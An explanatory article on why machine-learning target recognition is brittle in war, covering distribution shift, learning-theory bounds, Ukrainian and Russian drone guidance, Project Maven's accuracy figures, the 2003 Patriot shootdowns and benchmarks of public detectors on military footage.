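# Limits of machine learning in battlefield recognition: brittleness, training data gaps and the ergodicity assumption

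## How a learned system recognises a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military term for software that finds objects of interest in sensor data and classifies them. Early versions compared images with stored templates or followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Most current versions learn from examples instead. Developers collect thousands of pictures of tanks, trucks and people, label what each picture contains, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. A system built this way is a recogniser, whether it scans satellite images at a headquarters or runs on a chip aboard a cheap drone.

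A learned system's accuracy depends on how closely the scenes it encounters resemble the images it learned from. In war, that resemblance weakens as snow falls, the front moves, new equipment arrives, and the enemy uses concealment and deception. Engineers call the usual result brittleness, meaning that the system performs well under some conditions but its performance falls steeply outside them. The consequences depend on how the output is used. A wrong label may delay an analyst by a few seconds, but it can kill someone if it occurs aboard a weapon that picks its own targets.

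### From pixels to a track

A frame from a drone's video camera might be 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. The computer receives it as a grid of about two million points with three colour values each, and thirty or more such grids arrive every second. A tank may take up very little of the grid. If the lens covers 60 degrees, the frame spans about 1,150 m at a distance of 1 km, so each pixel covers 60 cm and a 7 m hull is twelve pixels long. At 300 m, the hull is nearly forty pixels long.

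The system first uses a neural network to detect objects in the image. The network is often convolutional, meaning that it slides small learned filters across the image and combines their responses layer by layer. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a score for how likely it is to contain any object of interest. The system treats everything outside the boxes as background and excludes it from later steps.

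Classification attaches a label to each box. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for every class $k$ on a fixed list, and many classifiers use the softmax formula, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, to turn these scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The output might be tank 0.86, armoured carrier 0.09, truck 0.05. Some detectors, such as the open-source YOLO family ("you only look once"), locate and classify objects in a single pass.

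Identification is narrower and means determining which model of tank it is and whose. This is difficult in Ukraine because both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks, and twelve pixels are rarely enough to tell them apart. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, March 2025), for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed people who build and use these systems, describes a chain that runs from detection through classification to tracking, with no separate step for identification. Where the software lacks that step, somebody has to identify the vehicle from other information, for instance which side of the front line it is on.

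Tracking software links the boxes around detected objects from frame to frame. It predicts from past motion where a box should be next, looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction, and outputs a track consisting of an identifying number, a position, a velocity and a forecast of the object's movement. A cruder method doesn't classify objects. It stores the patch of pixels around a chosen point and searches each new frame for the closest match, so it can follow a tank, a cow or a bush equally well. No step in recognition or tracking determines whether the object is a lawful target, because that depends on facts outside the image.

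The sensor matters as much as the network. An optical camera records reflected light, so it captures fine detail by day but little at night or in fog. An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. A running engine stands out in the dark, but the contrast changes with sun, rain and how long the vehicle has stood still. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes along its path, so that a short antenna works like a very long one. SAR works through cloud and in darkness, but its images are patterns of bright reflections that can change sharply when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees. A recogniser trained on images from one sensor is of little use on another without retraining.

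### Training and testing

A training example is a pair: a picture $x$ and a label $y$ that a human annotator gave it. For each example the developers compute a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output was. The usual choice in classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the annotator marked a tank and the network put tank at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it put tank at 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training changes the network's internal weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

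$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $\ell$ the loss.

A network with millions of weights can drive this average close to zero by memorising its examples. For that reason developers hold back a test set, labelled pictures that play no part in training, and report the error on those. (Strictly there are two held-back sets. Developers use a validation set to choose between versions of a network, and keep the test set for one final measurement, because a set that has guided many choices is no longer a fair judge.)

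According to CSIS, the Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 as volunteers who annotated footage from fixed cameras along main roads. It later built what it calls a universal military dataset. Volunteers and private firms did much of the labelling, under written rules that cover resolution, season and other factors. A separate validation set, which shares no content with that dataset, shows a given Russian tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than one large model. However, there is reason to trust each small model only in a narrower range of conditions.

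A recogniser gives a label and a confidence score, usually the highest class probability. The score matches how often the label is right only if the network is calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten of all boxes scoring 0.9 have the right label. Developers can measure calibration on held-out pictures and adjust the scores, and the adjustment then holds for similar pictures.

### What a test score assumes

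All of this assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair $(x, y)$, whether in the training set, in the test set or in later use, is drawn independently from a single fixed probability distribution $P(x,y)$. The distribution behind the training data is called the training distribution. It determines how often snow, tanks, side views and blurred frames appear, and in which combinations.

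Given the assumption, a test score means a great deal. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 bounds the chance that the error on $n$ test pictures differs from the long-run error in use by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big(|\text{test error} - \text{error in use}| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 test pictures and a margin of two percentage points, the right-hand side of the inequality is below one in a thousand, however the network works inside and however hard the task is. Without the assumption, the inequality gives no bound. A network with 2% test error may have 2% or 60% error in a new setting, and nobody can tell which from the test result alone.

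The independence half of the assumption fails in video, and the failure is easy to miss. A one-minute clip at thirty frames per second holds 1,800 pictures of the same tank under the same sky, so six clips yield more than 10,000 pictures but only six separate situations. Putting $n = 10{,}000$ into the formula therefore overstates the precision of the result. Splitting the frames at random makes the problem worse, because near-copies then land on both sides of the split and the test partly rewards memorisation. The Avengers rule against shared content guards against this if the team applies it to whole recordings, not just single frames.

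The other half of the assumption, identical distribution, failed in the same project. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their columns stopped driving freely along the main roads. CSIS reports that the roadside footage, and the models trained on it, became less useful. The new footage came from drones, and its angles, resolutions and object sizes were different.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

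A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one the system encounters in use. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of $P(x,y)$, the joint distribution of pictures $x and labels $y$, has changed, because different shifts need different remedies. They factor this distribution in two ways. $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ separates how often each picture occurs from the right label for it, and $P(y)P(x\mid y)$ separates how often each class occurs from how it looks.

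Snow shifts the distribution of input images, $P(x)$, towards white backgrounds. The probability of a label given an image, $P(y\mid x)$, does not change, because an annotator would still label a tank in snow as a tank. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Developers can correct for it by giving winter images more weight and retraining the network, but only if the training set contains some. Otherwise, the network has to extrapolate to snow-covered scenes from images taken in other conditions.

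A change in class frequencies, or label shift, is easier to overlook because every single picture looks familiar. Suppose a recogniser flags 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. On a test set that is half tanks, 98% of its flags are correct. On a road where one vehicle in 200 is a tank, 20,000 vehicles include 100 tanks, and the recogniser flags 95 of them along with 398 of the other 19,900 vehicles. Fewer than one flag in five is now a tank, although neither the network nor the look of the vehicles has changed. Label shift can be corrected by multiplying each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. But this requires knowing the new frequencies, which in a war means knowing roughly where the enemy's tanks are.

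The correct label for the same image can change too. Suppose the two classes are "military transport" and "civilian vehicle", and an army short of trucks starts to move its soldiers in delivery vans. The van looks the same as before, but its correct label is different. This change in $P(y\mid x)$ is usually called concept shift. A sharper camera won't help if the soldiers sit behind closed doors. A larger archive won't help either, because every old picture of such a van now has the wrong label. Correcting the error requires new labels or information from a source other than the image.

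A new type of vehicle is missing from the recogniser's fixed list of classes, but the softmax formula still divides a total probability of 1 among the classes on the list. The recogniser therefore labels the vehicle as one of the known types, possibly with a high score. In detectors that score each class separately, all the scores may stay low, in which case the detector treats the vehicle as background. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, has to be retrained for each new type of drone. CSIS found that the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then updates all its stations remotely. That is fast by the standards of military procurement, but until the update the network has no label for the new drone.

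Most real shifts combine more than one kind of change. The move from roadside cameras to drones changed the inputs and very probably the class frequencies as well, since different vehicles appear on a highway than along a trench line.

### Who picks the target

A drone with an onboard recogniser can do three different jobs, which news reports about "AI drones" often treat as one. It can home in on a target that a human has chosen. It can propose targets to a human, who decides. Or it can select and strike a target with no human action after launch, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

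Both sides in the war in Ukraine widely use homing, or terminal guidance, to counter jamming. With a Ukrainian module named VGI-9, the pilot flies the drone to the area by video link, finds a target on the screen and switches on the lock. The onboard computer then steers the drone to the target, though the pilot can still adjust the aim if the link holds. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, which cut the radio link within about 200 to 300 m, but a drone that has locked on from farther away no longer needs the link.

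The usual figures for terminal guidance come from CSIS, which reports that it raised the share of strikes that reach their target from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. Recognition range grew from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in optimal conditions. Bondar based these figures on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the hit rates, which gives them some support. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, the percentages come without a count of launches, and some of the sources sell the product.

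The figures are also not fully consistent. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a gain of three and a half to eight times. Elsewhere in the same work, highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50% by hand, so their gain would be closer to twofold. A hit means arrival within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone strikes the tank, though perhaps not where the armour is thin. A large improvement seems very likely, but its exact size is unknown.

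Whatever its size, it is weak evidence about recognition, because in terminal guidance a human identifies the target and the software only has to track it for the last part of the flight. The software compares the target with an image of it from moments earlier, in the same light and weather, so most of the shifts described above hardly affect tracking. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026) explains that once the operator of Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone has locked on, the drone follows a moving, high-contrast object without classifying it.

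Use has grown since those interviews. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. In 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, and the defence ministry ran what they described as the first large trial of guidance modules against moving ground targets. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to the target from more than 500 m away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven firms passed.

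That result is consistent with the older figure but doesn't confirm it. If attempts are independent, a module that hits 75% of the time would pass such a test 84% of the time, so one would expect about six passes in seven. But a module that hits only half the time would still pass half the time, and the published conditions don't list jamming or decoys. Brave1 also reported that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Because this figure counts total hits rather than hits per launch, it mostly reflects how many of these drones are flying.

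Proposing targets to a human is routine too, and it depends mainly on recognition. Avengers runs on the ministry's video feeds. According to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, the ministry in 2025 put its performance at about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams, with 2.2 seconds to detect an object. If 70% is the share of vehicles that the system finds, it misses three in ten. The ministry's figure has no accompanying false-alarm rate, and the example of the tanks and the cars shows why that rate matters. According to CSIS, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging at the time of the interviews. In РБК-Украина's *Год до войны без людей?*, a Ukrainian arms makers' council describes weapons similarly, saying that in most combat systems the algorithm detects targets and a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire.

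The evidence on weapons that select and strike targets alone is thinner, and it has shifted within about a year. In March 2025 Bondar found that such autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Several claims that Ukraine has it have appeared since then. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites experts who told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones find and track targets by themselves after being launched towards a rough area, sometimes more than 100 miles away. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, gives a third-hand account, taken from *New Scientist*, of one Ukrainian drone developer's recollection. The developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described a trial some two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones may have killed people. Irina Terekh, who heads the drone and missile maker Fire Point, was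 more cautious, saying in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a human should make the final decision and that her company's systems still need one at this stage.

The best-documented case is Russia's V2U drone, which carries an Nvidia computing module and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a version of the detector family mentioned earlier. Ukrainian technicians have taken apart intercepted V2Us. Those from June and July 2025 contained a modem for mobile-phone networks, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link. From this and the drones' behaviour, CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. In the most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us left a planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians and then attacked. This was before the first drones known to lack a modem, so human involvement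 in the attack is hard to rule out.

In Новини.LIVE's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, counts Molniya, Lancet and some Geran drones, along with V2U, among those that use AI to navigate and search for targets. He says an operator could set a drone to find a railway line, follow it, detect a train and attack the locomotive. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's description of the Molniya, which only follows what a human has marked. Newer versions may differ, or observers on the receiving end may not easily be able to tell a drone that searches for targets from one that follows a marked target. Footage is weak evidence. When the makers of the Lancet advertised smarter terminal guidance, Ukrainian specialists who studied one strike video told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.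 A wreck without a modem is better evidence because it shows that nobody steered the drone through a modem in its last minutes, though somebody could still have loaded a particular target before launch.

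## Brittleness: good results inside the trained conditions, poor ones outside

A drone that searches for its own targets will eventually encounter terrain, weather and vehicles that its developers never recorded, and its recogniser may not work there. Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) defines a brittle system as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. A military user has reason to add to this definition that nothing warns the operator when the system has crossed those bounds.

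Brittleness is different from general inaccuracy. Suppose one recogniser labels 60% of vehicles correctly in every season, and another labels 95% correctly in summer and 30% in snow. Over equal periods of summer and snow, the second, brittle recogniser has a slightly higher average accuracy, at 62.5%. But a staff can plan around a steady 60%, for instance by having an analyst check each label. The brittle recogniser's average is less useful for planning because it doesn't match the accuracy in either season.

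People also use "brittleness" for the effect of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered, typically by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Lohn counts these as one kind of out-of-distribution input but treats them separately from certification. He points out that any car enthusiast can drain a vehicle's brake fluid, and nobody calls cars brittle for that. Brittleness in his sense can result from a change of season alone, without an opponent.

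A US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 shows all three properties. An experimental recogniser had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it was right about 25% of the time, while its own confidence stood at 90%. (The 90% was the program's score for itself. It was not the accuracy that the testers expected.)

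The change, which the reporter called a subtle tweak, altered the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of objects at once, so nobody can attribute the fall in accuracy to any one of them. Simpson did not give the accuracy under the original conditions or the number of test images. The confidence figure is more worrying than the fall in accuracy. In a calibrated system, confidence would have dropped along with accuracy, and a user could have discarded the doubtful labels. Here, a rule to ignore every label below 80% confidence would probably have let most of the errors through. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

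### Project Maven against human analysts

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. It is now the best-documented military recogniser, though most of the documentation comes from officers' remarks and news reports.

The early accuracy figures for Project Maven differ widely but could both be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm reached about 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings a week into its first combat trials. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them. If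 a video shows 100 vehicles, and the algorithm correctly boxes 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but more than half of its detections are wrong.

Distribution shift was a problem for Maven from the start. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw the project, told reporters that a real location might have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos, or animals that had not appeared in them. He said the first five days of a deployment were important for refining the algorithm, according to IBTimes UK.

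In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led work on AI-enabled targeting at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, said the AI alone had a precision of 44% and analysts alone about 85%. When analysts used the AI to find where to look, precision exceeded 95% and the work took about an hour instead of more than five, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, gives a later comparison in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps' analysts 84%. Maven's training data leaned towards deserts, and its success rate fell in other environments.

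The difference between 44% and 60% may well reflect some progress, since the human figure hardly moved. But neither account describes the images, and the 60% may not measure precision in the strict sense, which is the share of detections that are right. The figure above 95% needs similar care. An analyst can quickly reject a false detection, so a recogniser that errs more than half the time can still improve the work of people who check it. An object the AI never flagged is harder to find, because the analyst no longer searches the whole area.

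According to Manson's book, as reported in The Economist's review *Point, click, destroy* (2026), models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The background had presumably changed much more than the people. The algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off, though the review gives no figures for either.

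In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models had not learned Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite imagery and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the long column of vehicles heading for Kyiv, and the system began to find things. According to Kraus, the corps was frequently passing potential targets to Ukraine by May, and on its busiest day it passed 267. People repaired the failure within months, but it took a great deal of work. *Point, click, destroy* mentions 10,000 labelled images for a single algorithm and more than 1,500 algorithms that the project narrowed down to about two dozen for Ukraine.

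The repair was incomplete, as Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it was deployed in Ukraine. At that rate, the 700 km² covered by O'Callaghan's exercise would yield 7,000 false detections. A human team with other intelligence might be able to work through them, but a weapon that treated each detection as a target could not be used with so many errors.

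Newer public figures mostly concern speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software platform built around Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. It also reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human analysts are still responsible for validating the AI's labels. If the number of targets rises tenfold and the error rate stays the same, errors also rise tenfold unless the checking keeps pace.

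Results aboard weapons are less impressive. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the United States is developing for a war in the Pacific. The Maven team adapted its algorithms to run on the drones and gave them a lot of data on Chinese ships, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson also blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so the recogniser is only part of the failure.

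### A hand-written rule can be brittle too

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules for recognising a threat rather than deriving them from training data, so the case helps distinguish problems specific to machine learning from those that also affect hand-written rules.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the better-documented case. Patriot classifies a radar track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the aircraft answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that requires a coded reply. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The criteria for this class were very broad because the engineers had based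 them on the many such missiles available worldwide. On 22 March 2003, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait began its descent. Its flight profile met the criteria, and it did not answer the IFF query. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

The system had no neural network, but it was brittle in the sense defined above. Its classification worked as long as friendly aircraft identified themselves, and two separate failures removed that condition. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning, and the battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board of inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the misclassification. Without a reply, the system gave a confident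 wrong answer, and neither crew knew why the reply was missing.

The criteria were too broad, whereas people usually call a learned system brittle because its experience was too narrow. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A rule that covers every anti-radiation missile in the world makes sense if such missiles are common and friendly aircraft are rare, but over Kuwait the reverse was very probably true. In that respect the error resembles the label shift of the tanks on the road, where false alarms outnumber real detections because real targets have become rare.

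Besides the recognition rule, the board named the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the routing of aircraft and the battery's poor communications as contributory factors. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led to a new classification.

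There is less evidence on the other shooting. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when he was killed. According to the AI Incident Database, which reprints the article, a US Navy aircraft was misclassified and a human then approved the attack. This account fits the pattern but doesn't establish which rule failed.

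Investigators of the Tornado case could read the criteria, identify the one that was too loose and recommend a tighter one, but a network with millions of weights has no such criterion to correct. Lohn draws a similar contrast with conventional braking software. Its designers decide in advance how a car should respond, so others can review the decision before anyone drives it, whereas a learned system's response to a particular scene emerges only when the scene occurs.

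### Lohn's case against the word

Lohn argues that neural networks may not fit his definition of brittleness, because they are not reliable enough inside their bounds and those bounds are not sharp enough.

He measures reliability against the standards for critical systems, which set tolerable failure rates according to the harm a failure would do. In aviation, these rates range from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. The best image classifiers of 2020 put the correct label first for somewhat under 90% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. At ten images a second, a system handles 36,000 images an hour. To meet aviation's most lenient standard of one failure in a thousand hours, it could make only one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of 0.99999997. The most lenient automotive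 standard is a thousand times stricter.

Classifiers have improved since 2020, but a few percentage points don't change the comparison, and Maven's published 60% is further from the target than ImageNet's figures were. Still, the arithmetic is too harsh because it treats every wrong image as a failure of the whole system. A tracker combines many frames, a second sensor can give a conflicting reading, and a human can intervene. Lohn accepts that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Errors in successive video frames of one vehicle are not independent, so averaging thirty frames helps a tracker much less than averaging thirty independent images would.

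To support the other half of his argument, Lohn degraded 1,000 random ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten levels of severity each. He then tested five standard networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually. With one kind of blur it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, still far above random guessing. The networks also had different weaknesses, with some tolerating changes in brightness and others tolerating noise. Many small blocked patches, which Lohn compares to snow, lowered every network's accuracy more than a single large patch covering the same share of the picture, a result that matters for winter warfare.

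Lohn found a similar pattern in published results on speech recognition. Deep Speech 2 got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of recordings of newspaper text read aloud, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. On recordings with real background noise, it got 21.6% wrong and the humans 11.8%. The machine's accuracy fell more than the humans' did, but neither collapsed. Lohn concludes that the decline is gradual and roughly comparable to that of humans, although he did not test people on his own degraded images.

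The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than his main claim that AI "is not so brittle". Average accuracy can fall gradually even if each individual failure is abrupt, as happens when each of 1,000 pictures flips from right to wrong at its own level of blur. The experiment also degraded the pictures without changing the viewpoint, sensor or surroundings, which did change in the Air Force test and between Afghanistan and the Philippines. Artificial degradation may be a poor guide to the effects of such changes. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) cites earlier research that found little or no correlation between a model's robustness to synthetic shifts and its robustness to natural ones.

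Lohn's point about unclear bounds holds despite these objections. If performance collapsed at a known point, an army could write that limit into the system's operating envelope, the stated conditions in which it has approved the system for use, but a gradual decline gives it no obvious place to set the limit.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

Learning theory has a precise way to ask how much a recogniser can lose when it moves from one set of conditions to another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, considered a yes-or-no task, for example whether an image contains a military vehicle. Let $S$ be the source domain, where the training data came from, and $T$ the target domain, where the system will work ("target" here has nothing to do with weapons). Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of all rules that the training procedure could produce,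 for instance all settings of one network's weights. Then every rule $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) + \lambda .$$

The left side is the error in use. The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error in the training domain, which an ordinary test on held-out pictures estimates.

The middle term measures how different the two domains look to rules of this kind. Take any two rules in $\mathcal H$ and note how often they disagree on source images and how often on target images. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two frequencies that any pair can produce:

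$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big| .$$

The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so developers can approximate it using unlabeled footage from both domains. They train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The worse the classifier performs, the smaller the estimated divergence.

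The last term, $\lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')]$, is the combined error of the best single rule for both domains. If that error is large, nothing the network can learn from the source will reliably work on the target.

Let $h^*$ be the best joint rule. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target image, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, $\tfrac12 d$ is 30% and $\lambda$ is 4%, the target error is at most 39%.

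Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new domain. Drone footage of delivery vans could be identical in two wars, even if the vans carry parcels in one and, as in the earlier example, soldiers in the other. The old test score and the divergence would be the same in both wars, but the correct labels would differ, and therefore so would $\lambda$. Any method that sees only unlabelled images must give the same answer for both wars, so it will be wrong in at least one. Developers who adapt a recogniser to new footage without labelling any of it are therefore assuming that $\lambda$ is small. This is reasonable for tanks in snow, because the snow doesn't change their correct label, but not for vans that start carrying soldiers.

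This theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large right-hand side doesn't imply that the recogniser will fail. For a large network, this limit is often too high to be useful. If $\mathcal H$ is rich enough to contain two rules that agree on every summer image and disagree on every snowy one, half the divergence equals 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. A richer $\mathcal H$ can lower $\lambda$, because it is more likely to contain one rule that suits both domains, but it can't lower the divergence. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often large networks fail in practice.

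### What scale has changed

Much of the evidence since about 2020 is encouraging. The simplest remedy for unfamiliar conditions, such as snow, is to include enough examples of them in the training data. In terms of the bound, more varied training data bring $S$ closer to $T$. Maven's overnight retraining added such examples for one war, and very large datasets include many conditions in advance.

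Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They tested it on sketches, unusual poses and other variants of ImageNet categories without training it on ImageNet. Ordinary classifiers score much lower on these variants than on the original ImageNet test, and CLIP reduced that gap by up to 75%. This result is more significant than a fix for a known weakness because CLIP was not designed for any particular shift.

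*Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on their original test sets and on shifted ones, including satellite images from other years and regions. Models that did better on the original test usually did better on the shifted one too, and the relation was close to a straight line on rescaled axes. If this holds on a battlefield, ordinary progress in computer vision has also improved robustness, and an army could choose the more robust of two recognisers by comparing their scores on an ordinary test. The paper also found exceptions, including some artificial image corruptions and a set of medical images.

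Results on road scenes, which are closer to military images than web photographs are, partly fit this pattern. Diet and colleagues trained three networks on cropped images of objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and signs, then tested them on other traffic datasets, in bad weather and in simulated rain and fog. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the network with the best ordinary ImageNet accuracy, was also the most robust to these changes. Yet classification accuracy could fall below 80% in heavy rain. Heavy rain harmed classification more than the placement of bounding boxes, while heavy fog harmed placement more.

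Better models lose less accuracy in new conditions or start from a higher level, but some loss usually remains. Accuracy in new conditions can rise in a straight line with ordinary accuracy and still be well below it, and developers need labelled images from the new conditions to measure the gap. Training data also become outdated. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), which studied network intrusions and malware, not images, found that performance suffers when only recent data are useful, because there is less to train on. Battlefield recognition could have the same problem if the vehicles in a war change every few months.

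### Off-the-shelf detectors on new military images

In May 2026 a group of European defence firms and research institutes presented a direct test of how well large-scale civilian training carries over to military footage. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of public detectors, six of them versions of YOLO, on military footage that no developer could have used for training, because only project members have access to it. The footage consists of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles marked. The vehicles include T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, howitzers, cars and vans, some of them obscured by trees or rain.

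The task was easier than the one a weapon would face. The researchers merged everything into two classes, "person" and "vehicle", so mistaking a tank for a bus did not count as an error. They tested each detector as its developers had released it (zero-shot use), and again after fine-tuning, or further training, on VisDrone, a smaller public collection of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs.

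The scores are average precision (AP), with a maximum of 100%. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the confidence threshold step by step gives a curve of precision against the share of objects found, and AP is the area under that curve.

| Detector | From the air, as released | From the air, fine-tuned | From the ground, as released | From the ground, fine-tuned |
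|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (large) | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 (extra large) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World (extra large) | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE (medium) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

No detector in any configuration reached 30%. RT-DETR's developers reported an AP of 54% or more on held-out pictures from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, under a stricter measure that also requires tighter boxes. The same version scored 15.9% by that measure on the military images. Some of the difference may come from the military set having more small and half-hidden objects, rather than from the change of domain. RT-DETR scored 54.9% on that set's large objects and only 7.7% on its small ones.

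Objects seen from a drone are usually small, a category that covers areas up to 1,024 pixels (a 32-by-32 square). With the camera described earlier, a tank seen from above covers roughly 800 pixels at 300 m and fewer than 100 at 1 km. No model exceeded 10% on the stricter measure for small objects seen from the air.

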